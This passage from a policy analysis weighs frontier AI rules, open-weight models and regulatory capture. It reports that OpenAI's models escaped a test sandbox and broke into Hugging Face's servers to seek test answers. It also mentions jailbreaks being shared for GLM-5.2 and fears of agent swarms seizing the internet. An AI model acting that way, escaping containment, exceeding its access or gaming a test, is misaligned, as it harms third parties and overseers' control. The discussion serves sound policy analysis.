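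Smaller developers, in the lower tier, have light duties. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or silence employees who raise concerns. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the section on penalties doesn't mention smaller ones.

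Requirements still jump at $500 million in revenue, but a company can anticipate the change because the test uses the previous year's revenue. Companies in either tier can release a model without the state's permission.

New York's RAISE Act copies these thresholds. Its final version won't bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An amendment changed the definition of a large developer from one based on computing power to one based on revenue, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amendment helped both smaller developers and the large ones that the law still covers.

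New York's requirements are in some ways stricter than California's. The amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement at least every two years, and they may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without one. They must also share the costs of the office that enforces the law "in pro rata shares", but the text doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If they were based on revenue, a company that had just passed $500 million would pay very little. If every developer paid the same amount, the law would create the kind of fixed cost that small labs fear. The office can decide this in its rules.

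Hardly any of the objecting companies would fall under either law today. Mistral's Large 4 took roughly 0.8 to 2 × 10^25 operations by the earlier estimate, so Mistral would need a training run at least five times as large to enter even the lower tier. Black Forest Labs makes image models, which usually need far less computing power and may not be general enough to count as foundation models under the laws' definition. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people have trained. Proton also falls outside both laws, even if it adapts a very large open model, because both are based on the computing power that the developer itself has used.

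Very large companies, however, can reach the upper tier with an open-weight model because both laws count all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. If Amazon trained an open-weight model with more than 10^26 operations, revenue from its online shop alone would put it in the upper tier. Alibaba would be in the same position in New York, whose law covers any frontier model deployed or operating in the state. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it.

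California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that those companies' models might become dangerous in future and that more legislation might then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider the views of the open-source community, among others. The review could lead to a higher computing threshold as training gets cheaper, and could also lead the legislature to extend the law to smaller companies.

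### What compliance costs, and what happened under EU data protection law

Published estimates of the cost of frontier AI rules are scarce. The best-known figures for AI regulation come from Renda and colleagues (2021), who studied the question for the European Commission before the EU adopted its AI Act. They estimated that a company with no existing quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Even the higher setup cost is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with €500 million in revenue. But these estimates were for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and left out the most expensive parts of a frontier regime, which are tests for catastrophic risks and security strong enough to stop professional hackers. The $10 million in the illustration might be too high for a transparency law like California's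 and too low for a regime that required such security.

There is better evidence on how a costly rule affects competition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data. Economists have used it to study what happens when a whole industry faces new compliance costs.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used, for example to place advertisements or count visitors. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU users. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The overall effect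 had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. In data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they found that about a third of the available apps left the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. They observed the changes in the number of apps directly, but the long-run estimates depend on the model's assumptions about which apps would otherwise have appeared.

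These numbers are weak evidence of how much a frontier AI law would shrink its market. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with a hobby app, who may well take the app down rather than learn the rules. A lab that has spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on its models won't quit over having to write a safety report. The frontier law's thresholds also exempt the student.

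The study of websites is more relevant because it shows small suppliers losing business through their customers' choices. A website unsure of its legal position could keep Google and drop a supplier it knew less well. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found something similar among 110,000 websites. Even sites that the GDPR did not legally bind reduced their use of outside suppliers, and Google's market share grew. A bank choosing an AI model could likewise pass over Mistral's if the best-known models carried a certificate from a US standards body and Mistral's did not. An exemption would not help Mistral, since the bank would see only that its model lacked a certificate.

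The first effect faded within months, though, which is a reason for caution. Customers may avoid small suppliers while a rule is new and return once they understand it. In AI, where a model leads for only a few weeks, even a temporary loss of customers could be expensive.

### How good are the replies?

Supporters reply that the proposals already exempt small companies. Hassabis would leave out start-ups, and OpenAI's June blueprint would require government evaluations only for the most capable models. The blueprint calls for a framework that avoids "locking today's industry structure into law". It would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it, so a lab would not wait indefinitely in a queue behind Google.

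This is a good answer for most small companies. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model would have no new duties under any of these designs. The answer is weaker for a company like Mistral, which wants to compete at the frontier. It would lose a capability-based exemption as soon as it caught up with the leaders, probably while earning a small fraction of their revenue.

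Another reply is that testing is cheap compared with training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million compliance bill would be 1% of that. But efficient labs spend far less. Mistral's training run for Large 4 took about 5.8 million processor-hours. On a rough assumption that renting a processor costs $2 to $4 an hour, the run cost between $12 million and $23 million, and the same compliance bill would be 40% to 90% of that. This comparison somewhat overstates the burden, because the total cost of a model also includes salaries, data and failed experiments. Still, the reply is much weaker for labs that train models cheaply.

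Small labs can afford some outside testing. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes third-party evaluations of its FLUX.2 models as part of the company's work against nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Those tests cover the main dangers of an image model, but are probably simpler than testing whether a language model could help plan a biological attack.

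OpenAI also argues that one common standard would spare small companies from following many. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, "especially at start-ups and small companies". State laws already differ. Illinois has added independent audits to the disclosure rules it shares with California and New York, and New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's.

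But a single rule saves money only for companies that would otherwise have to follow several. Mistral is below the threshold in both California and New York. A federal law with the same thresholds would save it nothing there, and one that started at 10^25 operations could give it new duties. A common international standard might help more, because the EU's AI Act already applies extra duties above 10^25 operations. If American and European regulators accepted the same test results, Mistral could test each model once instead of paying for two sets of tests.

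A threshold can even help the companies below it. If closed frontier models had to wait 30 days before release and an open-weight model three months behind did not, the open-weight developer would close about a third of the gap without working any faster. Amodei's proposed wait before companies use a new model to build its successors would slow the leaders more than a lab that relies less on AI to build its models. Such rules protect the leaders only if challengers have to follow them too.

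The claim that frontier rules hold back small labs is weak against the state laws, because they combine a high computing threshold with a revenue test and mostly require documents. It is stronger against a mandatory testing regime with a benchmark threshold and no revenue test, which is close to the later phase of Hassabis's plan. The company most likely to suffer would have a frontier-class model and a few hundred million dollars in revenue. Few such companies exist, but they are the ones most likely to take customers from the leaders.

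Exempting smaller labs completely would be hard to justify on safety grounds. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. By Epoch's measure, the model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. A company that is neither rich nor in the lead can still produce a dangerous model, so there is good reason to test models from such companies.

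Small developers would not necessarily have to pay the full cost of the test. CAISI could test their models at public expense, or an industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposes could charge its members in proportion to revenue. At the 0.02% that the larger company pays in the illustration, a developer earning $500 million would owe $100,000 a year instead of $10 million. Lower fees would not reduce what it pays its own security and testing staff.

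## Can an open-weight model meet a standard designed for a closed one?

Lower fees would help a small lab pay for tests, but an open-weight developer cannot meet some safety requirements however much it spends. For example, if a rule requires a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, an open-weight developer cannot comply once other people have copied the weights. The table compares what each kind of developer can do to meet six common requirements.

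| Requirement | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can do it | Can do it |
| Limits on who may use the model | Can refuse or block customers | Can set licence terms, which criminals will ignore |
| Monitoring of use | Can watch requests to its servers | Can watch only the version it hosts itself |
| Fixing flaws after release | Can change the model for every customer | Can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
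| Withdrawal | Can switch the model off | Can stop hosting it, but cannot recall copies |
| Incident reporting | Can report what it observes | Can report its own accidents and what others tell it |

### Before and after release

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and published a joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights came out, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026). The test was quick, and NIST explains that CAISI's estimate of the model's hacking ability had a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

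An open model is harder to test than a closed one. Testers can leave a closed model's safeguards on and see how much help a malicious customer could get. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testers need to know what it can do without them. They also get only one chance, because the developer can do little if somebody later makes the model more dangerous by connecting it to better tools.

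Once the weights are public, a developer has to limit users through contract law. Kimi K3's licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, but some companies that sell access to it must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot therefore has a legal claim against a cloud company that breaks the terms, but the licence is no use against a criminal gang. A developer can also keep control for a while by delaying publication. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left up to 12 days to watch how customers used it.

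Developers can mostly no longer monitor a model once users run it themselves. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI would probably notice and ban a hacker who used ChatGPT, but nobody can ban a hacker who uses a downloaded model. Someone else, such as a hospital that uses the model, can take over the monitoring. TechInformed describes guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that asks organisations to decide, before they connect an AI agent to real data, who will monitor it, review incidents and be able to stop it.

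Hosting companies could do some of the monitoring too, since most users of the largest models depend on them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But an attacker with enough hardware can avoid the hosts.

Whether a fix works depends on whom the flaw hurts. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A business that uses such an agent is the likely victim, so it has every reason to install a better version. A fix that stopped a model from helping hackers would reach everyone except the hackers, who would keep the old file. (The hijacking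 problem did not come from openness itself. OpenAI's open-weight model did at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study.)

Withdrawing a released model is the hardest requirement to satisfy. Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An open-weight developer could shut down its own service, Hugging Face could delete the weights from its website, and cloud companies could stop offering the model. Most law-abiding users would lose easy access, but copies already downloaded would still work.

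An open-weight developer can report a theft or an accident in its own laboratory within California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but it will not hear about most misuse elsewhere. Closed developers also miss incidents. KQED reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped them days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

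Lieu and Moran's bill might not have required a report of that attack, because OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped. The bill covers only a short list of serious events, and only if they happen outside structured testing.

### How the wording of a rule can ban open weights

A standard for frontier models might include two rules that don't mention open weights. The first forbids the release of any model that scores above a set level on a test of how much it can help someone build biological weapons. The second requires the developer to be able to cut off any user's access within a day. Mistral could meet the first rule with a model that scores below the limit, whether or not it published the weights. It could meet the second only by keeping the weights to itself, so that rule would ban open weights for every model it covers.

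A third kind of rule concerns the danger that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's June framework is an example, since it would let the agency act against a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Suppose two developers have identical models that could help with a serious attack. One sells access through a service that blocks nearly all dangerous requests and bans customers who keep trying. The other wants to publish the weights. The first developer might pass and the second would probably fail.

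The rule therefore limits capability only for open models. This may be fair, because the published model would be easier to misuse. How differently the rule should treat the two depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and an evaluator would have to test those safeguards as carefully as the model itself.

Several of the US proposals mix these kinds of rule. Hassabis's tests for cyber and biological dangers take place before release, so an open-weight developer could pass them. Amodei's November proposals would also let the government stop the use of a model, which no government can enforce against every private copy. The White House accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities during use. An open-weight developer could comply if this means retesting the model as better tools appear, but not if it means watching what users do.

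Even rules meant to be neutral can be harder for open-weight developers to meet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), recommends that regulation focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone. Either kind of developer can reduce capability and risk before release, but an open-weight developer gives up most enforceable controls by releasing the weights.

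The Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, has proposed a rule that open models could meet. The leading labs want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models yet safe enough to publish.

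### Removing dangerous abilities before publication

If users can remove a model's safeguards, a developer can try to limit the harmful capabilities the model learns in the first place. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

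Moonshot then tested the released version of the model and a version trained without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, and the version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

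So the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Anyone can now download a model that is more than twice as good at these tasks as its predecessor. One likely reason for the small effect is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it already had K3's security knowledge before the filtering began. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

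O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) got a much stronger result with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of related material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after ordinary training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

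But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge but leaves most of the ability to reason about a document. K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a larger model might infer more of the missing information.

The two experiments suggest that filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge about particular pathogens sits in a fairly small set of texts that a developer can find and leave out. Skill at exploiting software comes from the same training that makes a model a good programmer, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. A standard could reasonably call for biology filtering from any open-weight developer that trains a model from scratch. For cybersecurity, it would have to rely more on testing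 the finished model.

Researchers are also looking for ways to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones during training. One approach is modular training, which divides a model into parts. Amodei has described work on it by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising for open-weight safety.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

The case for stricter treatment of open models rests on what happens when a test misses something. Suppose that one in every 100 models that pass has a dangerous ability that the testers overlooked, and that criminals then use it to do $100 million of damage a month. A closed developer notices after two months and fixes the problem. The expected damage per release is:

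1/100 × 2 months × $100 million = $2 million

If the model is open, the misuse continues until better defences make it harmless. If that takes two years, the expected damage is:

1/100 × 24 months × $100 million = $24 million

The second figure would fall to the level of the first only if testers missed a danger in just one of every 1,200 open models. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever an open model stays dangerous for longer than a closed one. It supports a wider safety margin for open models even when both kinds have the same capabilities.

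The right margin depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, which protects users who install the update from every model that exploits it. Biological defences take longer. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for strict biological tests than for strict tests of everything.

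The same applies to cybersecurity, though less strongly. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. This leaves defenders less time to use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model.

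### Marginal risk

Open-weight developers reply that regulators should look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already available. They argue that blocking a new model protects nobody if it can do no more harm than one anybody can already download.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

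Closed models are a poor baseline. A criminal who uses one has to get past its safeguards and avoid a ban, and the developer may withdraw it. The same ability is more useful to an attacker in a model they can download, so K3.1 Pro could add to the danger without outperforming any closed model. Comparing it with other open models is better, and gives Moonshot a stronger case than the one it made. In Moonshot's own tests, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, more than K3.1 Pro did. On this measure, K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already get for free.

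Judging each model only by its marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose that five developers in turn each publish a model that solves a further 5% of the tasks. Together the releases add 25 percentage points, but a regulator who looks only at marginal risk would approve all five because each adds so little. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date. Alternatively, it could set an absolute limit for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and use marginal risk for the rest.

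A marginal-risk rule would be lenient on European developers for now. Stronger Chinese open models are already available, so attackers could often find a dangerous ability of Mistral's Large 4 elsewhere. This also makes a purely American or European limit less useful, since it would hold back Mistral while the Chinese models stayed online. The marginal-risk rule would become a burden if Mistral caught up, because whoever publishes the most capable open model has to justify the whole increase in danger.

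### Amodei's position in July

Amodei set out his view of open weights in a statement on Anthropic's website, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) dates to 27 July. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies had signed a public letter defending open weights, and some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

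He opposes a ban on business use because it would miss people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also shield American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his aim. He worries more that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret.

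He asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Governments should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it helps Chinese companies get around their shortage of chips.
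- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first two measures are aimed at China and would hardly affect Mistral, unless a rule against distillation also covered ordinary research that uses other models' outputs. The third would apply to any European company with a capable enough model. It goes much further than the White House's test programme, which was about to exempt at least some open-weight models.

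Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous, rather than anyone deciding in advance. This is a fair reply to the charge that he wants a ban, but it leaves open what happens when a model fails. A closed developer could add a stricter filter or limit access to approved customers, then take the test again. An open-weight developer would have to change the model itself, as Moonshot did, or keep it closed. If the best models all have dangerous abilities that nobody knows how to remove, a mandatory test would in practice prevent developers from releasing the weights of frontier models.

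He also concedes that the tests would work only if they were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Without such an agreement, European open-weight developers could face tests that their Chinese competitors avoid.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Amodei doubts that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face has a recent counterexample. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models escaped from the isolated test system and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July to look for the test answers. Hugging Face shut them out two days later, still without knowing who was behind the attack.

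To work out what the intruders had done, the security team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, two of Anthropic's models, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Soni and Singh add in a Reuters report, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass cybersecurity questions to an older model.

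The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the timeline and listed the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work took hours instead of days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

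GLM-5.2 showed Hugging Face how far the intruders had got, which the company needed to know to be sure they were gone. Another AI-assisted system had raised the alarm, and Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. News reports that credited GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack overstated its part.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The software developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

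The Hugging Face incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail a defender in an emergency, and that a good open model can take its place. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. In June, a few weeks before the attack, Axios reported that hackers were sharing ways to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the open model the defender used. Nobody has counted the attacks it helped with. The incident also doesn't show how dangerous open weights are, because the intruders were closed models with some of their protections switched off. It is better evidence that developers of closed models need rules for their internal testing.

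David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This applies the marginal-risk argument to closed models, and it holds only where the Chinese models are equally good. The four-to-seven-month gap in hacking skills suggests that the best American models could still help attackers more than Chinese models do. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

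Closed developers can meet part of this need by giving approved defenders versions of their models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to such a programme. A standard could require every frontier developer to run one, with a quick way to approve a company under attack. But a small hospital is unlikely to have signed up in advance, and it might not want to send stolen passwords to an outside company during an attack. It would be better off with an open model, provided that models as capable as GLM-5.2 could pass whatever test the standard set.

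## Are the leading labs using safety to protect their market position?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the leading AI companies to slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed the same day. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, says that people would call such an agreement a cartel in any other industry.

### The essay and its critics

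Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders check that they had. He did not want them to stop training models. His most urgent fear was that more capable agents would repeat July's attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed that an extra year or two before models became that dangerous would greatly reduce the risk.

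His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They might cap the computing power used in training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a US law firm.
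3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

The first step costs Anthropic money and makes it less secretive, which makes the promise more credible. The other two would also bind its competitors, and the economic case for or against the plan depends on that difference, according to Il Foglio. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, whose servers the agents had attacked, was similarly divided, opposing a slowdown but supporting independent evaluators.

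Mistral objected on 18 September that rules of this kind would favour the companies already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had made the same case at length five days earlier. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but did not want a few Silicon Valley companies to write them. He called their plan a cartel and gave two precedents:

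- In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, gave three credit-rating agencies official status without publishing how others could qualify. The companies whose bonds they graded also paid them. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.
- In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law. They had argued that cars were so complex and important to safety that manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

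The accusation is older than Amodei's essay. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, according to techtrenches.dev's *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times has also described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies".

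Critics can point to a phrase in Amodei's essay, which says that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He seems to mean that no company would lose by being careful. But a rule that removes the pressure to cut corners by letting careful companies keep their lead also gives the companies behind them less chance to overtake.

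### The antitrust waiver

The second step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat a pact to slow AI progress the same way, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. The companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

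Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The difference matters because companies can warn each other about a security flaw without restricting competition, but agreeing on how much computing power to use does restrict it. A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough for Amodei's second step.

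The companies may not need an antitrust waiver just to talk to each other. Lehane said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for one. Several antitrust experts told Reuters that the authorities had already said companies may share information on cybersecurity. Lawfare, a US legal publication, has described another option, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had asked for such guidance by November 2025, which suggests that the company didn't invent the legal problem for its 2026 share listing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) nevertheless calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

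The most powerful sceptic is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which enforces competition law. Three days after the essay appeared, he told an audience at Georgetown University that he was highly suspicious of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said, according to The Indian Express. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

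Ferguson was right to focus on the combination, because an exemption alone could help Mistral. Suppose the leaders agree to halve their pace, and a lab four months behind them continues at the old pace. It gains half a month on them every month and catches up after eight months, provided it doesn't rely on copying their models. A cartel usually benefits competitors outside it. The leaders would protect their position only if a regulation also slowed the outsiders.

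Ferguson's suspicion partly reflects a general view of regulation, though. In a speech in Seoul a year earlier, the FTC (2025) cited the best-known academic work on regulatory capture and a presidential order against rules that reduce competition. Ferguson also takes the incidents seriously. According to aicentral.blog, his agency disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their AI agents and disclose what goes wrong.

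### How a safety rule can protect the companies it regulates

President Trump responded to the essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation because it benefits them.

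He started from the fact that a government can do things no company can, such as forbidding someone to trade. An industry can use this power to obtain subsidies, keep out newcomers, fix prices or weaken a substitute for its product. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine. Each producer stands to gain enough to make it worth lobbying and offering politicians votes and money. The cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to organise against the rule.

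Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers relied heavily on trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, a business that trucks threatened less. The pattern suggests that the power of the affected industries helped to shape limits that states justified as protecting roads.

Open-weight models are a substitute for closed ones. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that a company selling closed models will favour rules that make open-weight models harder to publish, whether or not it also believes those models are dangerous.

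Steven Salop and David Scheffman added a second mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They showed that a leading company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. If competitors have to charge more or sell less, the leader can raise its price too. Holding its sales constant, the effect on its profit is:

change in profit = units sold × (rise in price − rise in its own cost per unit)

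Suppose the leader charges $10 for something that costs it $6 to provide. A safety rule adds 10 cents to its cost per unit and $1 to that of its smaller competitors. If they raise their prices and the leader can then charge $10.50, its profit per unit rises from $4.00 to $4.40. The leader gains even if no competitor goes bankrupt, and it doesn't need to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

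But if competitors outside the rule keep the price at $10, the leader's profit falls to $3.90. This could easily happen in AI, because a US law cannot make a Chinese developer's downloadable models more expensive to publish. Companies that host models already on the internet would not have to raise their prices either. The strategy would work better with customers such as banks and government agencies, which might refuse to use a model without American approval.

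Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this mechanism to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Anthropic voluntarily accepts a burden that becomes an advantage once governments impose it on everyone else. The article also borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold illegal alcohol on Sundays. The article argues that Anthropic plays both parts.

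The size of the burden depends on how the law defines a frontier company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic can easily afford that $200 million a year. Each year, the same fee would take roughly 6% of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September, although evaluators would have less to check at a smaller developer. The essay, however, calls for regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies". Under such a rule, the competitors facing higher costs would be OpenAI, Google and xAI. Mistral would be affected only if the law also covered foreign developers. Anthropic's June framework would cover those that are large enough.

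### Signs of capture, and the FINRA model

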